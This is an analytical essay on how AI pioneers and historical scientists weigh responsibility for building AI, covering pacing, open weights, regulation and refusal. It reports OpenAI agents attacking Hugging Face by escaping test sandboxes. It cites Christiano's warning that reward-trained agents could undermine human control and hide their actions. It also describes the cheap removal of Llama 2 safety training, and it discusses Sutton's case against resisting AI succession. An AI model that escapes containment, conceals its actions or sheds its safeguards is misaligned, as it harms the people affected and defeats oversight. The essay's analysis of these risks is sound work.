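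This looks like the race to the top working as Amodei describes, though Altman also had other reasons to act. *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that he had already told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other laboratories. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed his company, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing both firms of racing. Amodei's example may have influenced what Altman promised more than whether he promised anything.

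### The need to lead, and OpenAI's charter

OpenAI argued for being among the leaders in AI before Anthropic existed. It wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI's capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In 2023, it added a technical reason in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

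But any company can use this reasoning to justify almost any increase in speed. If Anthropic needs the lead to have influence, so does OpenAI, and each new model gives the other company a reason to release a better one. Amodei admits this problem, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in front, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes.

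In its charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

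The promise in OpenAI's charter fits the argument for building carefully better than anything else the company leaders have written, because a person who builds AI only to make it safer should not mind if someone equally careful builds it first. The promise also sets a condition for giving up the lead, which Amodei's account of leading does not. But OpenAI itself decides which rivals are aligned with its values and how close they are to success. The charter provides no outside judge, even though a company in a close race has a strong incentive to conclude that its rival is not careful enough.

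In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited the clause as a safeguard, along with a cap on investors' returns meant to remove the temptation to take dangerous risks for profit. OpenAI gave up the cap in its 2025 restructuring. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

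The status of the stop-competing clause is less certain. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out the ideas that now guide OpenAI and omits the clause. Desmarais took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI still had the charter on its website in late June 2026, and Altman expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But working with a rival for a while is a much smaller commitment than ceasing to compete and helping it.

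### Altman, Hassabis and Sutskever on release, secrecy and profit

Altman shares Amodei's conclusion, but while Amodei worries most about careless developers and authoritarian states, Altman's *Our principles* gives more weight to the danger that a handful of companies will control superintelligence. He therefore wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Desmarais reports that Altman compared AGI on his blog to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued that the solution is for nobody to have the ring.

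OpenAI treats wide release as a safety measure. It releases each new level of capability so that society can understand it and adapt before the next one arrives, a method it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI had hesitated to publish GPT-2, an early language model, in full. Altman now calls the worry behind that hesitation "misplaced", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

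The release of GPT-2 in 2019 did no great harm, but it is poor evidence about the risks of a model that can help to design a pathogen. Gradual release gives society time to adapt only if the steps come slowly enough. Altman recognises the first problem and proposes that society build general defences, such as countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He also says that OpenAI may have to give its users less freedom to increase resilience. By September he acknowledged that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

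Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been less enthusiastic about early release. He said in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer while researchers used it on more scientific problems, as DeepMind had done with protein structures. His laboratory is part of one of the world's most profitable companies, so he depends less on outside investors than Altman or Amodei, but Google's need to respond to ChatGPT still changed what he could do.

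Ilya Sutskever went furthest in trying to avoid commercial pressure. He was a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, but left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By late 2025 he had moved some way towards Altman's view and said he saw more value in releasing AI gradually, partly so that people could see for themselves how powerful it was.

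They also differ on secrecy. Sutskever wrote to OpenAI's other founders in 2016 that it would make sense to share less of the science as AI became more powerful, and in its 2018 charter OpenAI likewise expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Amodei's plan depends on publishing safety techniques so that rivals can copy them. The two positions are compatible if a company publishes its safety methods and keeps secret the methods that make models more capable, although the same research often improves both safety and capability.

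Money is part of the plan for both Amodei and Altman. Amodei wants to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, because a careful company that went bankrupt would persuade nobody. Altman presents OpenAI's enormous spending on computing power as a way to make AI cheap enough for everyone. Sutskever originally treated income from products as a distraction. His plan removed one reason to rush, but a company with no products also lacks the customers whose preferences are supposed to drive a race to the top.

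### Hinton's objection: join the safer company, or slow everything down?

Hinton told Channel 4 News in November 2026 that it was good that Anthropic was at least warning people and talking about safety. But Kennedy reports that he was not convinced the company should press on because China might get there first. Hinton asked whether a researcher should join a company that worries more about safety than the others, in the hope that it gets there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway".

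Anthropic may well be more careful than its rivals, but that does not mean a talented researcher does the most good by working there. A new employee may make the company's models safer but also help it release them sooner. The same person could instead test models for an outside evaluator, do safety research at a university or help governments write rules.

Kennedy's paraphrase of Amodei's reply, that Anthropic should "plough on regardless", no longer describes his position well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls for companies to slow down because AI has been helping to build its own successors since about the summer of 2026, and progress has become drastically faster. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, could take over the whole internet. He can now argue that a researcher need not choose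 between joining and slowing down, because the head of a leading company, unlike an outsider, can offer to slow down if others do the same.

He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, so he and Hinton continue to disagree about how much to slow down and what a company should do until its rivals agree. Hinton's alternative depends on governments that may not act.

Amodei is less convincing about the past. He writes that slowing down "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but governments could also have used the time. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complains that Congress can take several years to act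 while AI advances quickly. He argues that early laws might have missed the most important risks, because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, but a slower industry would have given legislators more time to find out.

### Paul Christiano weighs his own contribution

Paul Christiano is one of the few researchers who have tried to estimate whether their own work on AI did more good than harm. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

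At OpenAI, Paul Christiano helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the model towards answers that this program scores highly. Christiano had considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. The method later helped to turn language models into useful assistants such as ChatGPT, so a technique that Christiano developed for safety also made AI more attractive to customers and investors.

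In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano published an assessment defending this work. He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had implemented a basic solution. Building one also gave them real failures to study, and several more ambitious safety methods use the same components.

He then considered the harm. RLHF made AI more useful and so more profitable, but he thought it was not yet very important to companies' income and that others would have developed it anyway. Holding it back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden jump. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He estimated that this work brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

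A critic thought this estimate was far too low. The critic argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, most of it due to RLHF. Christiano answered that the chat format and easy access mattered more than the training method. He said people had not noticed how good language models had become, but would have found out soon anyway.

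The dispute depends on how much difference one person's work makes, and the answer must apply to both the harm and the good. If somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, Christiano did little harm by developing it, but he also did little good. His work did more good than harm only if having the method early helped safety researchers more than it helped the companies racing to build stronger models. That is possible, but there are no good data on it. His estimate of a "few days", like Hinton's of "a week or two", is a guess by someone with a personal interest in the answer.

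By September 2026 he was much more worried. In Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He gave two main reasons:

- AI might soon automate AI research completely. Within six months of that point, it could produce more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade.
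- Companies train their agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done.

If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to make it safe, which makes his change of view more striking.

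In the same statement he announced that he was returning to OpenAI. He took a seat on the board of the non-profit that controls the company, and on the board's Safety and Security Committee, where his task is to oversee OpenAI's safety work. He does not carry out that work himself, although Semafor described him as joining OpenAI's "nonprofit safety team". He wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

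His public estimates then rose. In September he put the risk at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. In November, Constantin (2026) reported the higher figure in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and quoted him as saying of AI laboratories' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now".

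He had also given a lecture in Toronto that month, in a series named after Hinton. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes two more figures from the lecture. Christiano saw perhaps a 20 per cent chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop his listeners from living normally, a broader outcome that includes collateral damage. He also said that an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Wilkins's opening sentence omits that condition and presents the coin flip as a forecast for the next year or so.

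Wilkins objects that Christiano's position on OpenAI's board undermines his warning, and asks why someone who believed the warning would not spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". But it is consistent to think that a company is dangerous and needs stricter directors. The important question is whether the directors can restrain the company.

Other researchers discussed this on LessWrong, an online forum about AI safety, in replies to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). One quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, under which the Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Another pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and running them inside the company, before any release. A third saw the appointment as another sign that AI companies had captured the field of AI safety.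 Readers also asked whether Christiano had signed an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2021. He said that he had signed the standard one, which he had not mentioned publicly before, and that he no longer held shares in the company.

Christiano's position on the board is not strong either. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the agreement with California required the non-profit to add a director who does not also sit on the for-profit company's board, and that Christiano's appointment met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline. Only two of the non-profit's 11 directors are now not on the company's board. Christiano asked people not to treat his joining as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

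## LeCun, Ng, Li and Huang: responsibility lies with use

Hinton, Bengio and Amodei disagree about who should restrain AI, but all three think that building a powerful model already calls for restraint. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun want scientists to be free to do research and publish general-purpose models, and want the law to deal with the products made from those models and how people use them. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Jensen Huang of Nvidia share part of this view, though both ask more of developers than Ng does. Huang is an engineer and businessman, not an AI researcher, but his company makes most of the chips that train AI models.

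### Regulating research and regulating uses

Ng's usual example is the electric motor. Engineers can put a motor in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thinks it would be absurd to hold the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. He used this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that LeCun and Li also opposed. In February 2025 he proposed in his newsletter, The Batch, that people talk about "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety", arguing that a general technology becomes safe or dangerous only when somebody applies it.

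A law on uses might require a company to show that its diagnostic software works before hospitals buy it, whatever technique the software relies on, whereas a law on research might require a laboratory to pass tests before it finishes training a model that nobody has used yet. Ng's preference for regulating uses has advantages, because a regulator can count missed tumours far more easily than it can judge the potential of an unfinished model, and existing laws on medical devices, lending and fraud already cover many uses of AI. Focusing on uses also fits the usual conditions for blame, since a scientist who publishes a general method rarely knows how a particular person will use it.

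But a general-purpose model differs from a motor because it contains knowledge of chemistry, computer security and persuasion, and its developer decides which requests it should refuse. As Thompson argued about oil executives, people can be responsible for making an accident likely even if they didn't foresee the details.

LeCun's main concern is that knowledge should spread. In June 2026 he criticised the US government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and compared the move to banning the printing press. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, quotes him as saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He expects people to need many AI assistants from different cultures, much as they need more than one newspaper. At Meta he saw outside developers build on the company's published Llama models. He left at the end of 2025 and founded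 AMI Labs, which develops "world models", systems that predict the consequences of actions, and also plans to publish its work.

LeCun holds companies responsible when they run AI badly. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents were "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did what people had asked of them and that OpenAI had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes.

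Yet that attack is a problem for a rule that begins with products, because OpenAI was testing the models internally. No customer had misused them, and a law on products would have applied too late. LeCun could reply that OpenAI was the user, and that breaking into another company's computers is harmful whoever does it. This is a good answer, but preventing the next attack means setting standards for how laboratories run dangerous experiments, which is a way of regulating research. His position makes more sense as a defence of free ideas and publication than of every experiment.

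LeCun also said in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, as long as people set proper safety standards, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The comparison supports Bengio's position at least as well as LeCun's, because aviation authorities examine a new design before it carries passengers, and both manufacturers and airlines answer for defects. Bengio asked for similar oversight of AI companies in 2023.

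### Li on scientists and public institutions

Li created ImageNet, the huge collection of labelled photographs that helped start the deep-learning boom, and now also runs the company World Labs. She agrees with Ng and LeCun that policy should protect open research. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, she wrote in the Financial Times that AI policy should be based on science rather than science fiction, be pragmatic rather than ideological, and support the whole field, including universities and open-source developers.

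Ng and LeCun mostly ask governments to leave research alone, while Li also wants governments to pay for it. She has long campaigned for public computing power, so that universities can study AI without depending on companies. She also says scientists have a duty to explain their work calmly and accurately to the public.

In 2025 Li helped lead an expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI. In its report, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that there be a system for collecting reports of serious incidents. These duties would apply to developers before anyone knew how people would use their models. Li therefore accepts some regulation of general-purpose models, even though she opposed SB 1047.

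### Hinton, Li and Ng on stage in August 2026

Hinton, Li and Ng debated these questions at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. The best account is Buntz (2026), *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. The debate took place two weeks after the news of the Hugging Face attack, and Hinton called the recent escapes from test environments "scary". He also described University of Toronto research on a new kind of computer worm. An ordinary worm looks for the same known security flaw everywhere, but this one uses a language model to find new flaws, so it can keep spreading.

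Ng and Li accepted that AI creates security risks. Ng objected to the story that AI is becoming "a separate species that could take over the world". He said companies spread such fears to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models", which developers publish for anyone to download.

Li thought the choice between open and closed models was a false one, and blamed journalists for encouraging it. She compared AI with nuclear physics, where scientists generally publish their findings while governments tightly control uranium and other fissile materials. Her distinction is more useful than Ng's because it allows controls on something dangerous before anyone misuses it, without restricting the science behind it.

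Hinton was also suspicious of companies but drew the opposite conclusion. He said all industries would prefer not to be regulated, as tobacco companies did, and that AI companies had spent heavily to persuade people that regulation is a brake. He called regulation a steering wheel that lets people develop AI in a direction that works for them. He also said nobody should leave the rules to people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

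Li also told the audience that AI is "a tool". In a narrow sense this is true of any software, but it assumes that a person decides what the software does. Hinton gave examples of agents doing things that nobody intended. Bengio similarly warns in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* of AI systems that pursue their own goals. If he is right, making users responsible will not be enough, because some harms will be ones that no user chose.

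They also disagreed about jobs. Ng cited a survey that a chief executive had described to him, in which AI had replaced only 1.4 per cent of the people who had lost their jobs. A Gallup survey from early 2026 gives this some support, since 1 per cent of unemployed people who had been laid off named AI or automation as the reason. But neither figure covers people whom companies never hired. Hinton expected many office jobs to disappear, as ditch-digging did when mechanical diggers arrived, and said paralegal work was already disappearing.

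Li replied that every job consists of several tasks. A nurse, for example, might welcome software that keeps records and checks prescriptions, and would still have many other tasks to do. Li was less interested in the forecast than in how governments should respond, and called for investment in education and in the communities that AI affects. She said that fear "does not help policymakers make rational policy". The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* reports that all three agreed that education would decide whether society benefits from AI.

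### Is alarm irresponsible?

LeCun, Ng and Huang think the warnings are wrong and that issuing them is irresponsible, partly because the warnings frighten people and partly because they help large companies shut out competitors.

Huang made the first charge most forcefully, in an interview with Ezra Klein that the New York Times published on 23 September 2026. When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, Huang answered, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). He called such predictions hurtful and said they might put young people off going to college. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also called it irresponsible of Hinton to make them and said that alarm was hurting the industry.

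Hinton had already conceded part of this. In August he told CNN that estimates like his are a "wild guess", because nobody has enough evidence to calculate a precise figure. In October he answered Huang in the Guardian with his comparison to a bus that has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. In another part of his answer, reported by Constantin, Hinton said that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue AI agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". He also said that "you don't get a second chance" if AI takes over.

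The two men agree that the 10 per cent figure is not a measurement, but disagree about whether a scientist should mention a danger that nobody can measure. Hinton has the stronger argument, since nobody can wait for good statistics on human extinction. But his bus comparison is too simple, because a passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, whereas giving up or delaying AI might also delay new medicines.

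Huang also makes forecasts. He told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent covers several decades, so the two forecasts do not directly contradict each other. But Huang's is stated with more confidence and is no better supported by statistics.

The harm Huang describes is real to some extent. Ng told the Las Vegas audience about a high-school student who became depressed while using ChatGPT and wondered why she should bother learning to write as well as it did. LeCun told Forlini that leaders who say AI could kill everyone are "incredibly destructive" because they terrify the public. But this doesn't show that the warnings are false, and a scientist who believed in a serious danger and kept quiet would mislead the public too. It is fair to ask scientists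 to say how uncertain they are, as Hinton did on CNN.

LeCun makes the second charge most forcefully. In November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had exaggerated the dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal, and he would stay in control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Amodei denies ever seeking such a ban. Huang also has a commercial interest, because fear of AI can turn communities against the data centres that buy his chips.

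### The forecast about radiologists

Huang's best evidence against Hinton is a forecast Hinton made at a conference in Toronto in 2016. Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that ten years later, radiologists use AI for many tasks but are still in short supply. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training places that year. Average pay had reached about $520,000, some 48 per cent more than in 2015.

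Huang explains Hinton's mistake by separating a job's purpose from its tasks. A radiologist's purpose is to help diagnose and treat patients, and reading scans is one of the tasks. In an interview quoted by Lockwood, Huang said that computer vision had become "completely superhuman" and that the number of radiologists had grown anyway. When each scan takes less time, hospitals can order more. Hinton has since admitted he gave too much weight to image analysis. He told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

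The forecast was bad, and if medical schools had followed the advice that came with it, patients would now face a worse shortage of radiologists. Huang says alarm put some people off radiology. This is plausible, although the shortage has other causes.

Hinton's error about hospitals is much weaker evidence about extinction. He was roughly right about what the technology would learn to do but wrong about how hospitals would respond, and his warnings about losing control depend mainly on what the technology can do. He has also erred in the other direction, since he long believed AI smarter than people was much further off than he does now. His record is a reason to distrust his dates, including his remark that people have only a couple of years to adapt.

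Huang read out a longer list of failed predictions at a technology conference in September 2026. 龙 reports in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠* that the list included the fear that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release and the prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code within a year. The fear about GPT-2 was exaggerated. The prediction about code was too early for the economy as a whole, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so it does not show that people who expect rapid progress are always wrong.

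### Huang's rule for the companies

Huang dismisses the forecasts but is strict about the companies' conduct. He told Klein that a laboratory that cannot control its product should not ship it, and that if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He said companies that sell unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability, and he supports independent safety auditors. He also said Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI laboratories put about 80 per cent into making models more capable. He expects the laboratories to reverse that balance.

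Klein cited the letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories wrote that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. Huang replied that nobody was forcing the companies to release products before testing them. He said he had never before known company heads to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability law to slow down.

This resembles Thompson's point that "I had no choice" is rarely a valid excuse. A company remains responsible for a reckless release even if its rivals are reckless too. But rejecting the excuse does not remove the pressure from rivals. Liability can counteract that pressure only if executives expect courts to punish them, and only for harms that leave someone able to sue.

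### Barto and Sutton

Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta shared the 2024 Turing Award, announced in March 2025, for their work on reinforcement learning. In this method, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Companies now use it to train chatbots and agents.

When the award was announced, Barto told the Financial Times that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was bad engineering practice, and compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. His criticism does not depend on a forecast of extinction. It puts the burden of proof on the company that releases the software, just as a builder must show that a bridge will hold before it opens, without critics having to prove that it will fall. This standard conflicts with OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which relies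 partly on public use to reveal what a model can do.

Sutton questions something that nearly everyone else in the debate takes for granted, which is that people ought to stay in charge. In a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession", he said that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not resist it. He set out his reasons on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
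2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. He thinks people can choose to see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them. He wants people to try to make the future good and prefers voluntary change, but he warns against feeling that being here first entitles humans to stay in control.

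Bengio could accept the first three steps and conclude instead that people should build the institutions they lack. The fourth step is doubtful, since the cleverest people do not generally run the world today. Even if succession were inevitable in the long run, it would still matter when it happened and what became of the people alive at the time. Sutton's preference for voluntary change also counts against an AI that seizes power, or a company that builds one without asking anybody. On his view, a pioneer would not do wrong simply by handing over power, but could still do wrong by creating bad successors or forcing them on people.

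### A hard case: models with published weights

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. A company that keeps them on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If it publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. LeCun sees publishing weights as sharing knowledge, but it is also close to handing over a finished product, so it tests whether research can be separated from use.

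The question became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). The Trump administration considered restrictions. Huang led an open letter urging it not to restrict open-weight models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others initially signed the letter (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI and Google added their names within days, but Anthropic did not sign.

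Suppose a company trains a model to refuse questions about making pathogens and then publishes the weights. A stranger retrains it to answer them, and a terrorist uses the result. Under Ng's rule, we would correctly hold the terrorist responsible, and perhaps the stranger. But the rule does little to prevent the attack, because a person planning mass murder is unlikely to worry about product law.

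The company could also have expected the retraining. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one graphics processor and less than $200. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. When the weights are public, however, other people can undo that work with more fine-tuning. The company cannot take the model back once it is published, so its last chance to prevent the harm is before publication. Even if it bears little blame for what the terrorist does, it has a forward-looking responsibility to find out by then what its model could help someone do.

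This does not justify banning open-weight models. Most of them cannot help anyone cause a catastrophe. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The Hugging Face attack also showed that keeping a model closed does not make it safe.

The letter's supporters also argue that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts this, particularly in biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials while a defence would take years. Which side benefits more probably varies by field, since a software company can release a fix much faster than anyone can vaccinate a population. Amodei's company competes with open-weight models, but his point about biology does not depend on his motives.

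Li's comparison with nuclear physics helps but does not settle the matter. Physicists can publish freely because a reader still needs uranium to build a bomb. People can copy a model's weights as easily as a scientific paper, but the weights work as soon as someone with enough computer chips runs them, so chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. Huang's business is selling powerful chips, and Amodei wants the United States to stop selling them to China.

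The two sides are closer on testing than their insults suggest. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and supports exempting weaker ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly recommends that regulators consider capability, risk and enforceable controls, not openness alone. Huang's rule supports a similar approach, because publishing weights amounts to shipping a product that nobody can recall. Ng's motor argument does not, because it exempts a general technology however powerful it becomes. His argument is still a good guide for most AI, where courts can identify the user and compensate the victim, but it fails for the few models that could help someone kill many people before any court could act.

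Tests before publication would also have to cover developers abroad. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a common view that open models trail the best closed ones by three to six months, so a dangerous ability that an American company keeps behind safeguards could be free to download elsewhere within six months. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and include China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten it too.

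## Scientists who refused to take part

A few scientists have argued that a person who foresees serious harm should refuse to do the work, rather than do it and test its safety before publication. One person can refuse immediately, without a law or an agreement between competitors, but this often changes very little because it does not bind anyone else.

### Wiener and Weizenbaum: declining the work

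Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Soon after the Second World War, a researcher on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He gave four main reasons:

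- Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information is not "a necessarily innocent act".
- The scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it.
- Spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use it.
- Guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and would do nothing to protect Americans.

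Wiener's last reason is weaker now, because armies also use guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and to hit military targets fairly precisely. A scientist who refuses to take part relies on a forecast as much as one who agrees. Wiener's second reason is stronger because it concerns who will control the weapon, whatever it turns out to do.

Wiener accepted that scientists must sometimes limit what they share, but he objected to letting the military set the limits. He wrote that he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". He knew that the company could still get the paper from the government with enough effort, and he called his refusal a protest "pro forma". He welcomed the chance to raise the moral issue in public. He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage.

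In *Pure Science*, Fenwick (1947), a columnist in the socialist paper Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Fenwick was right about missiles, since the United States went on developing them and had intercontinental ones in service little more than a decade later.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, extended the argument from weapons to computing in general. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not make computers do certain things, even if computers can do them.

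His main examples were the judgements of courts and psychiatrists. *Judging Computation* quotes him as accepting that computers can make such decisions, and may even make correct ones, but insisting that they "ought not be given such tasks". He thought a computer would reach its decisions on grounds no person should accept. Greater accuracy would not have met this objection, though it might meet Sharkey's complaint about inaccurate systems in policing and courts.

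According to a summary by the education researcher Stephen Downes, Weizenbaum also named two kinds of research that scientists should avoid. The first is work that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second is work that clearly has irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. Weizenbaum's example was speech recognition. According to *And finally …*, University of St Andrews lecture notes on the book, he thought it might cost too much even for a large hospital, while the navy could use it to control ships by voice and others could use it to monitor telephone calls.

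Engineers developed speech recognition anyway. It became cheap, and it now helps both people who cannot type and people who want to eavesdrop. Weizenbaum was right that it would make surveillance easier but wrong about its cost. His criterion is too broad, because almost every general technique has irreversible effects that nobody can fully foresee. It would also have ruled out the telephone if applied strictly. He admitted that his judgements had moral force only for himself, so he was asking other scientists to make such judgements, not necessarily to share his.

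*Computer Power and Human Reason* tells a cautionary story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think moral opposition was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative. The bombing continued for years. People who join a project to make it less harmful, as Amodei recommends, also risk adding a new harm without removing the old one.

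### Exit and voice

Wiener and Weizenbaum were deciding whether to begin a project, but a person already working on one faces a different choice, which the economist Albert Hirschman analysed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining and arguing (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

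Leaving an organisation and criticising it from within can weaken each other. The people who care most about an organisation's faults are often the first to leave, so it loses its best critics. But managers are more likely to listen to an employee who might really leave.

Hirschman also saw that people can leave an organization and still be harmed by it. A parent who takes a child out of a bad state school still has to live among the people it educates. In such cases, he argued, exit makes most sense when people resign in protest and then fight from outside. The dangers that worry AI researchers are of this kind, because a researcher who quits is no safer from a runaway AI system than one who stays.

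Scientists can refuse in three ways, each with different effects. Those who decline the work keep their skill or knowledge out of a project from the start. Those who leave quietly withdraw it later, but outsiders learn nothing. Those who leave in order to speak also give the public a reason to ask questions, which may matter far more than the lost labour.

### Rotblat: leaving quietly

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first and wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using it. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had given up its bomb project,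 and Rotblat asked to leave.

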